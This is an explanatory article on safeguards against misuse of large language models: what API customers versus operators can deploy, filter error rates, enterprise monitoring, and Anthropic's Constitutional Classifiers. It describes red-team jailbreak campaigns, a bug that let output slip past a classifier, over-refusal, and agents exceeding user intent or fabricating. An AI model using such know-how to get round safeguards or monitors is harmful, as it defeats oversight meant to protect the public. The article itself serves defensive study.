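# AI safeguards that need a model's internals and safeguards that work through an API

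## What is inside a model, what an API shows, and how filters are scored

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers use safeguards to keep people from misusing them, for example to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Some safeguards read or change the numbers that a model computes while it processes a request. Others check only the text that the user writes and the text that the model writes back.

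A company can use only safeguards that act on what it can see or change. The operator of a model, the party that runs it on its own or rented machines, can inspect every step of the computation. Many companies instead use a model through an API, an interface to a model that someone else runs. For example, a firm that builds a homework helper on another company's model sends text through the API and receives text back. An API customer like this cannot install a safeguard that needs more than the interface returns.

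### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user types "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" The software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. These vectors then pass through the model's layers, often several dozen, one after another.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what a layer does in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector for "mix" can take in something from the vector for "cleaners". A second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to what is already there:

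vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

A token's vector at any layer is therefore its original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call these vectors activations, and there is one for every token at every layer. The model computes its activations afresh for each prompt, while its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay the same for every user.

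Models produce a large number of activations. A hypothetical model with 60 layers might produce a vector of 8,000 numbers for each token at each layer. A 500-token prompt would then produce 30,000 vectors, or 240 million numbers, before the model writes the first word of its reply.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, "Never" might get 0.40 and "Do" 0.25. The serving software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the reply is complete. Reasoning models generate their working, called the chain of thought, in the same way before the reply.

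An API returns the end of this process and little else. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's main API call, lists the extra data that customers can request with a reply. The list includes reasoning tokens, though only in encrypted form, but not activations. Customers can also request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for customers of its Gemini models, explains that a log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. The 0.40 for "Never" therefore becomes about −0.92.

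APIs do not always provide even log-probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message for models in the GPT-5 series: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets customers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's API. This layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves their field empty. It also omits Claude's reasoning, although Anthropic's native API can return a summary of it.

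Operators have commercial reasons to limit what an API shows. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a paper on adjusting models from outside, notes that they often hide logits to reduce the risk of model theft. Exposing log-probabilities carries a similar risk, since outsiders can use them to infer details of a model's architecture.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

White-box access is access to a model's weights and activations. Black-box access is access to its inputs and outputs only, and grey-box access adds some internal signals. An operator has white-box access to the model it runs, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). Publishing the weights affects how well every safeguard is likely to work. Most API customers have black-box access, perhaps with a few internal signals.

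Log-probabilities are the simplest borderline case. They give more information than the text because they show which other tokens were close to being chosen, but they don't directly show what happened in the layers that produced them. Their usefulness to a customer depends on how many the provider returns. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, compares a model with a further-trained version of it by measuring how the ranking of likely next tokens has shifted. Only the ranking matters, so the method works equally well on logits and log-probabilities. But with only the top five tokens from each model, the two lists may hardly overlap, leaving little to compare.

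Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Through a fine-tuning endpoint, a customer uploads examples, and the operator trains a version of the model on them and hosts the result. The customer changes the weights without seeing them. OpenAI is restricting this access. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

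Authors agree on the two ends of this scale but disagree about the middle. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed scheme for outside testers. It classes log-probabilities, logits, fine-tuning on custom data and observing activations as grey-box, and changing activations or fine-tuning with one's own training objective as white-box. It places the raw chain of thought under black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box, along with logits and samples of internal logs. *Diff Mining* classes next-token distributions as grey-box, while *Adapting in the Dark* treats a full set of output probabilities as black-box and starts grey-box access at raw logits.

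In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define grey-box access differently. They focus on investigating incidents, and their grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts (the standing instructions that a product gives the model), document stores and records of tool use, but nothing from inside the model. Their typical example is a business that deploys another company's model. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the same business has black-box access if it gets only text back. Neither usage is wrong, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their levels idealized and say that real access is often fragmented.

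The label "grey-box" is therefore of little help in determining which safeguards can be used. It is safer to ask which signal is available and whether one can only read it or also change it. A probe is a very small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, so it needs read access to them, while steering needs write access because it adds a chosen vector to the activations as the model runs. Neither method can work with log-probabilities alone.

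Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can let testers use some grey-box and white-box tools through a special API while keeping the weights on its own servers. A company could technically offer customers a similar service, but the ordinary interfaces described above do not provide one.

### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard can sit in four places between training and reply: the training data, the weights, the software that serves the model, and a separate program that reads text.

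A developer can act earliest on the training data, by removing harmful material before training so that the model never learns from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this under data curation, as a way to keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities.

Further training can then build a safeguard into the weights. The same report describes adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when users try to get around its refusals, and machine unlearning, which aims to suppress harmful capabilities after the model has acquired them. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the effects of this training, but can remove them with further training.

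The serving software is the program that loads the weights, runs the layers and picks the tokens. Code in this software can read activations as they appear, alter them, or stop a reply halfway. Because this code doesn't change the weights, an operator can add or remove it without retraining the model. Someone who obtains the weights does not get this code with them.

The last place is a separate program that receives only text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes it as a layer between the model and the user that inspects outputs, and optionally inputs, and blocks or modifies whatever violates a policy. The layer may be a dedicated classifier, a set of fixed rules, or the model itself used as a classifier. The last option uses a full language model, but whoever sets it up still only needs to send and receive text. OpenAI's API has a setting that runs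 moderation on both the input and the output of a request, and a customer can also put its own filter in front.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, divides mitigations more coarsely, into model-level and system-level. It notes that some mitigations, such as classifiers and user monitoring, may also suit companies that build on a model. This two-way division can put an activation monitor and a text filter under the same heading, although only the text filter will work through an ordinary API.

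Developers combine safeguards at different places in a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors around it.

### Error rates and thresholds

A classifier, whether it takes activations or text as input, usually produces a score for each exchange. Its owner sets a threshold, and the system flags every exchange that scores above it. How to handle a flagged exchange is a separate decision. The system may block the reply, or pass the exchange to a second check or a human reviewer.

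The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, so one rate means little without the other at the same threshold. Some vendors let customers choose the threshold. Google's Vertex AI, according to *Beyond Training*, offers five threshold values across four categories of harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that the thresholds of moderation filters often lead to either missed cases or overly cautious refusals.

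The flag rate, the share of all exchanges that the system flags, is easier to measure because an operator can calculate it from live traffic without knowing which exchanges were harmful. If harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is very close to the false positive rate.

When harm is rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a filter catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 0.05%. It would also flag about 500 harmless exchanges, so only about 2% of the exchanges it flags would be harmful.

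| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,490 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 510 | about 999,490 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises about 510 flags, and 10 of them are right. That is about 2%. The filter has not malfunctioned: a tiny share of an enormous harmless group is simply much larger than the whole of a tiny harmful one. Statisticians call the share of harmful cases in the traffic the base rate. Write p for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate. The share of flags that are right is then

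p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful instead of 10, about two thirds of the same filter's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the original base rate, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%, fifty times lower.

Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only leads to a closer look, 510 cases out of a million is a manageable number to review. But closing an account because of a single flag would be wrong about 49 times out of 50.

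An average can also hide where the false alarms occur. If all 500 were in 10,000 exchanges about virology, the filter would wrongly flag 5% of them. Students and researchers in the field would find the product annoying to use, while almost nobody else would notice.

The false negative rate is harder to learn from live traffic. The missed cases are among the roughly 999,490 unflagged exchanges, and with only 10 harmful exchanges in total, each miss changes the rate by ten percentage points. Developers therefore have to estimate the rate on harmful examples they collect or write themselves, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those examples resemble what real attackers try.

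## Which safeguards each party can deploy

A company can tune a safeguard's threshold only if it can install the safeguard. The table below covers five kinds of safeguard. One is circuit-breaker training, which changes the model's weights so that the internal states leading to harmful output no longer produce coherent text. Another is account-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many exchanges from one account or several linked accounts.

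| Party | Text filters | Probes | Steering | Circuit-breaker training | Account-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What the safeguard requires* | Text only | Reading activations in the serving software | Writing to activations in the serving software | Retraining the weights | Stored text or flags, linked to accounts |
| Developer serving its own closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across its customers |
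| Cloud platform hosting a closed model | Yes | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes, for traffic it handles |
| API customer | Yes | Only on a substitute model | No | No | Yes, for its own users |
| Company hosting open-weight models for others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across its customers |
| Organisation running an open-weight model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own users |

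A "yes" means only that the party has the necessary access. Training a probe also takes labelled examples, and circuit-breaker training takes machine-learning engineers. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model may have neither.

The developer and the customer also see different things, which the last column doesn't show. A developer can notice the same attack on many customers, but within each customer it may see only an API key. The customer knows which employee or member of the public wrote a message, but it can't see anyone else's traffic. They can share some of this knowledge. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes user profiles, a feature that lets a customer send Anthropic metadata about its own end customers.

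### Cases between operator and customer

Cloud platforms are the hardest to classify because the same cloud company may sell the same model under two arrangements. Anthropic processes customers' data on Claude Platform on AWS, in Microsoft Foundry, and on the Anthropic-managed version of Google Cloud's Claude service. The cloud company processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, either Anthropic or Amazon could therefore process its data, depending on which product the bank chose.

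A platform that runs a closed model on its own machines computes the model's activations, so it could technically run a probe on them. But the developer still owns the weights, and the contract between the two companies determines whether the platform may add a probe, steer the model or retrain it. Whatever the contract allows, the platform's customers get only text back.

API customers can use fine-tuning endpoints to retrain a model in limited ways, for example to add refusals. Circuit-breaker training needs a training objective that refers to the model's activations, which customers can't specify through an endpoint that accepts only examples.

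A customer of a company that hosts open-weight models is also an API customer, but it can download the same weights. If it runs its own copy on the same text, with the same system prompt and numerical precision, the copy will compute nearly the same activations as the host's. The customer can then probe its copy's activations. If it rents machines and serves the model itself, it becomes the operator, which the bottom row of the table covers.

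### What current APIs expose

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities from GPT-6 models only if they turn off reasoning by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. As of December 2026, Anthropic's list of API features includes neither log-probabilities nor fine-tuning.

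Customers can use log-probabilities, where available, to improve a text filter. For example, a customer can ask a small model, with reasoning off, whether a message breaks a policy, allow only "yes" or "no" as answers, and set a threshold on the probability of "yes". Without log-probabilities, the customer gets only the yes-or-no answer.

OpenAI also sells or gives away ready-made parts for text filters. Its moderation endpoint classifies content that customers send, and OpenAI keeps none of that content. On November 16, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI added a free classifier for approved organisations. The classifier helps them prioritise images for human review as possible child sexual abuse material, and gives a separate signal for images that AI may have generated. Since October, OpenAI has also offered the Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed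 answers, with up to 400 questions per request. Customers could use it to check one message against a long list of their own rules.

As it winds down fine-tuning, OpenAI also stopped new jobs on July 2, 2026 for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Customers that can still train extra refusals into GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 may not keep them for long, because OpenAI will retire both models on January 14, 2027. The software company Tessl wrote in 2026 that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Gemini on Google's Vertex AI and Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Because the source is a vendor's blog, customers should check the platform's terms for the particular model before relying on it.

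None of these interfaces returns activations. A company hosting open-weight models could sell them, since it controls the serving software, but sending them in bulk would be clumsy. The hypothetical model in the previous section produces 240 million numbers for a 500-token prompt, or about 480 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the prompt is a few kilobytes of text. The activations from one layer would still take 8 megabytes. It would be more practical for the customer to upload its probe, which can be as small as one vector of 8,000 numbers, and for the host to run it and return a score. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, grew out of a similar idea. It hosts open models and runs researchers' code on their internals.

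### Probing a substitute model

An API customer can't probe the closed model it uses, but it can run a smaller open-weight model on the same text and probe that instead. The customer feeds each prompt and reply into the substitute, reads the activations at a chosen layer, and passes them to a classifier it has trained on labelled examples. This takes much less compute than generating a reply because the substitute only processes existing text.

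A rough calculation gives the scale. Running a model over existing text takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a substitute with 8 billion weights and an exchange of 2,000 tokens:

2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 trillion operations

A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would need about a third of a second to screen each exchange, or less than two hours a day for 20,000 exchanges. To screen live traffic, the customer will still have to pay for the GPU around the clock. The customer also needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for the weights and someone to maintain the system.

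The main drawback is that the activations show how the substitute processes the text, which may differ from how the closed model does. This matters little for some purposes, such as detecting whether a conversation is about nerve agents, because the topic is mostly a fact about the text and a decent substitute will probably represent it. But if the closed model can follow a coded or highly technical request and the substitute can't, the probe may have nothing to detect. The substitute also never receives the closed model's hidden reasoning, so a probe on the substitute is poorly suited to detecting, for example, whether the closed model is deceiving the user.

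A probed substitute has the same access to the closed model as a text filter. Because that access doesn't justify extra work, a customer considering a probed substitute should compare it with an ordinary text classifier of similar cost on the same labelled examples.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, built a close relative of this for coding agents. The target was "persona drift", in which an assistant gradually stops following a user's earlier instructions during a long session. A white-box method called persona vectors can track such shifts in a model's activations, but users of closed APIs can't apply it. Wang instead used BGE-m3, a small open model that turns a piece of text into a single vector, to compare each user prompt with two sets of short "anchor" sentences. One set describes good working habits and the other describes known mistakes. The score is

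drift score = similarity to the closest good anchors − similarity to the closest bad anchors

where each similarity is a weighted average over three anchors. The system raises an alert if the score falls below −0.032, or if the prompt is very similar to any single bad anchor.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, which a separate language model had labelled. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector reached 0.92 on synthetic prompts, but Wang used those while developing the method, so the held-out figure of 0.83 is more trustworthy. The largest gain came from rewriting the anchors from abstract maxims into concrete first-person sentences, which raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79. A slower model that read prompt and anchor together added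 less than 0.001 and took 36 times as long.

Wang describes the signal as coarser than persona vectors and recommends combining the two where possible. Drift is different from misuse, so the 0.83 for drift does not predict how well a similar filter would catch someone seeking help with a weapon. Detection also did not reliably change behaviour. When Wang fed alerts back to six commercial models, they fabricated less, but three other measures showed no significant overall effect.

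### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Account-level monitoring needs stored data, and many businesses don't want their AI supplier to store any. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't keep prompts and replies after answering. Safety systems can still check each request as it passes through, but they can't compare the text of requests sent on different days. Anthropic does keep the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements.

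From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

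Many customers in regulated industries found the retention rule difficult to accept. Anthropic announced an alternative in September, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and opened a public beta in November. It divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Running the model and the automated monitoring | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments |
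| Storing prompts and replies | The customer, in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys |
| Receiving and investigating flags | The customer's security team |
| Paying for storage and data transfer | The customer |

The monitoring systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database. When they find one of these, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no prompts or replies, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations. The customer's team can look up the text in the customer's storage.

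In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, supported this arrangement, in which the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection. Unlike outside reviewers, the bank's staff also already have clearance to read its confidential material.

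EFS gives customers a monitor's results but no new access to the model. They cannot inspect or retrain the monitor, or read activations themselves. Sending flags to the customer makes sense when an outsider has stolen its credentials, but it is a weaker check when the people misusing the model are the ones who receive the flags.

Customers also lose some functions. Under EFS, Anthropic's own API does not accept new batch jobs or run Anthropic's managed agents. Customers that use their own encryption keys can't get structured outputs (replies in a fixed data format) from the most capable models. Anthropic reserves the right in its documentation to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place". Before signing, customers should ask how that applies to text held only in their own storage.

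OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, sends flags the other way, to OpenAI. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or replies. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. The signal lets OpenAI act on an account even if the customer does nothing. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's eligibility for zero retention on particular models after written notice. Its staff can then review content that its classifiers flag.

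### A hospital's choice

A hypothetical US hospital wants an assistant to draft discharge letters and answer clinicians' questions about drugs. It expects 20,000 exchanges a day, each about 2,000 tokens long. It worries about stolen staff logins and about employees seeking help with diverting drugs or harming someone. It can use a closed model through an API or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

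To use the closed API, the hospital first needs a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law (HIPAA) requires before a supplier handles patient data. Eligible organisations can now accept a standard agreement online with either Anthropic or OpenAI. Both agreements exclude some features. For example, Anthropic's API rejects requests that use code execution or batch processing, and OpenAI's agreement does not cover live web search. Organisations with a zero-retention arrangement cannot use Anthropic's online process, so a hospital that also wants EFS should arrange both with Anthropic beforehand.

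The hospital then gets the developer's safety training, its checks on each request and its account-level monitoring without building anything. It can also add its own text filter. At GPT-6 Luna's standard price of $0.10 per million input tokens, screening 40 million tokens a day would cost about $4, plus a small amount for the filter's output. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter would raise about 10 false alarms a day, which one person could review. The hospital can also log which member of staff sent each message and look for unusual use, such as questions about anaesthetics sent from a ward clerk's account at 3 a.m.

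The hospital can't install a probe, steer the model or retrain it with circuit breakers. If the developer's classifiers too often block emergency doctors who have good reasons to ask about lethal doses, the hospital can't directly adjust those classifiers. It also has to retest its own filter whenever the developer replaces the model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model.

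The hospital could use every safeguard in the table if it ran the model on its own machines. It could train a probe on its own records to treat questions about overdoses differently when they come from the emergency department. Patient text would never leave the building, and the model would change only when the hospital changed it. The hardware is a serious expense because a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, more than a single 80-gigabyte GPU holds.

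A hospital that ran an open-weight model itself would lose the safeguards that a developer runs around a closed model. The model would keep the refusals its developer trained into it, but no outside company would check requests or watch for stolen logins. If criminals using a stolen login at the hospital were also using accounts at five others, the hospital could not tell from its own logs. Its staff would have to build the filters, collect the labelled examples, and keep the system working at night.

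For a hospital without machine-learning engineers, the closed API is probably the safer choice, because the hospital would have no one to build and run the extra safeguards on its own machines. A hospital with such engineers, or with a firm rule against sending patient text outside, has a better case for the open-weight model. It could also combine the two, using a small open-weight model on its own machines to screen requests before they go to the closed API. The hospital would then own the probe and could tune it to its wards, but the probe would read only the small model's activations.

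## Filtering inputs and outputs from outside the model

Developers and API customers can both filter the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Much of the work of building a filter is deciding what it should catch and finding examples.

### From a written policy to a working filter

A filter's policy has to cover what to allow as well as what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic around a written list of rules, called a constitution. Its chemical-weapons example restricts acquiring and purifying certain chemicals and scaling up their production, but permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the rules on what is permitted, a classifier can easily learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

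The next step is to collect labelled examples. A new filter has few real attacks to learn from, so Sharma and colleagues generated their own examples. They used a model that had not been trained to refuse to write questions in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies. Software translated and paraphrased the results and combined them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognize the content rather than the wording. Contractors also wrote harmless conversations, which helped keep false positives down.

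Training continues after the filter goes live. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 talk at a security conference, describes a filter whose training also began with synthetic prompts. Automated agents now attack it continuously, and its builders retrain it on the attacks it missed and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. They release a new version only if it still catches as many attacks as before and its false positives stay within a set limit.

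The builder sets the threshold by running the classifier on harmless traffic. Suppose the builder has 10,000 harmless conversations and will accept a false positive rate of 0.1%. The builder sorts the conversations by score and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that ten conversations are flagged. Ten false positives are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Checking a very low rate takes a lot of harmless traffic.

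Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, so they had to set two thresholds. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The tightest limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs. They allowed a rate of up to 5% on single questions and an increase of up to 5 percentage points on harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

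Chat products show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the end must either delay the reply or act after the user has seen it. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* instead uses the text so far to score, at each token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The system stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. The classifier is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its own activations into the score, and it doesn't use the activations of the model it guards.

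Write s_t for the score at token t, and y for the label of the whole reply, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The training minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t of cross-entropy(y, p_t)

where p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × (highest score so far)

The next-token term preserves the classifier's ability to read text, and λ sets its weight. The cross-entropy term penalises predictions that differ from the label. In use, a single high score ends the reply, so the highest score so far determines whether the reply continues. Training on that score alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the top-scoring token. The weight on the highest score, ω, therefore started at 0 and rose to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

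This kind of filter is more likely to raise a false alarm on longer replies, since any token can cross the threshold. The threshold therefore needs testing on replies as long as those the product produces. An API customer can filter a stream this way too, by holding back each piece of text until its own classifier has scored it.

The last decision is what the system should do when a filter flags a request or reply. Blocking stops the harm but reveals to an attacker that the attempt failed. The system can also pass the request to a weaker model, or let the reply through and log it for review. Anthropic describes a milder response to suspected spam or malware, in which the system adds instructions to the system prompt before Claude answers. A product can combine these responses, for example by blocking only the flagged content with the highest scores and logging the rest.

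### Choosing a classifier

Builders can choose from four main kinds of text classifier:

| Kind | Who can use it | Running cost | How to change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's moderation endpoint | Anyone the provider accepts | Often free | The provider decides the categories; the customer can set thresholds on the scores |
| Downloadable guard model | Anyone with suitable hardware | A GPU for a fairly small model | Train it further |
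| Model that reads a written policy | Anyone with suitable hardware, or through a host | Higher, because it reads the policy and reasons before it answers | Edit the policy |
| Prompted general model | Anyone, including API customers | The model's price per token | Edit the prompt |

A moderation endpoint is the easiest filter to start with. OpenAI's returns scores for a fixed list of harms such as violence and self-harm, which suits a public chat product but won't cover a company's own rules. Anthropic has offered API customers, on request, free extra safety filters that detect potentially harmful prompts in real time.

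Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, comes in sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights and includes a version that scores a reply token by token. Anyone can run these models without sending text to an outside company, but the models are trained on their developers' definitions of harm, and using a new definition usually requires more training.

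OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 as an open-weight model with 20 or 120 billion weights, takes the policy as part of its input. A games company could give it a rule against sharing cheats and revise the rule the same day. The model reasons about the text and returns a decision that a reviewer can check against the policy. Reading the policy along with each message takes more compute. If the policy is 2,000 tokens long and the message 200, the model reads eleven times as much text as a classifier that learned the policy in training, although the software can store the computation for the policy and reuse it. OpenAI said at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate.

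A prompted general model needs no training, so it is the quickest kind of filter to try. Two comparisons from 2025 seem to conflict on how well it works. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested specialised filters then on the market. Some caught almost nothing when a user asked a harmful question directly or used an unfamiliar jailbreak. Asking a general model whether the question was harmful worked much better. However, Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run than three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which had 32 worked examples in its prompt.

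The two results are compatible if the training data matters more than the kind of classifier. The commercial filters had to cover many customers' problems, while Anthropic trained its classifiers on large amounts of data about one narrow policy. A company with a few hundred examples is probably better off with a prompted model, and one that can generate good examples at scale should consider training its own classifier. Both should count false alarms on their own traffic, because a general model can flag a harmless request over some far-fetched way it could cause harm.

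### How well the first Constitutional Classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, because a person trying to make a chemical weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so a trick that works once is of limited use. The researchers tested a prototype and an improved version of their filter, and most of the well-known figures apply to only one of them.

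The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. Each had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten set questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out a total of $95,000. It told participants how the system was built, and for most of the programme let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

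To judge the answers, the researchers collected replies from a model without safeguards and listed the key facts in them. Another model then counted how many of those facts appeared in each answer. An answer passed if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. The best participant reached six by combining several reports. Many of the higher-scoring reports also gained points by exploiting the grading, so the scores probably overstate how useful their answers were.

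The researchers used the best participant's result to estimate the effect on a long process, assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this treats the steps as independent. In practice, a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next, so the real chance could be much higher.

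The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error. The output classifier had flagged the replies, but the code around it let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

For the improved version, the team trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a much longer list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques they had not used to augment its training data.

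| | Red-teamed prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | Human attackers, an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | About 95% of attempts blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
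| Added compute | Higher than the improved version | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 points is only 19 extra refusals. The rate was higher on questions about chemistry. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, far below 44% but several times what the chemical-weapons filter added. At the reported compute overhead, a company that spends $1 million a month running its model would pay about $237,000 more a month for the filters.

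The improved version added little overhead and did well in automated tests, while the evidence from human attackers came from a much stricter system. The classifiers made attacks much harder, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's later account of the work, reports one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty.

In a test on prompts from the red-teaming programme, safety training alone let 14% of the attacks through. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A filter that checks only the input or only the output can miss harm that depends on both. The system's successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore checks them together and adds probes.

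### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Cybersecurity is a harder subject for a filter than chemical weapons, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Without its safeguards, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, it could hack as well as Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public. When Fable 5 returned after a temporary withdrawal that month, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block:

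| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
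| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests can look exactly like a criminal's, and a better classifier wouldn't solve this, because the conversation doesn't prove that the client agreed. Anthropic therefore blocked the whole category of requests for the time being.

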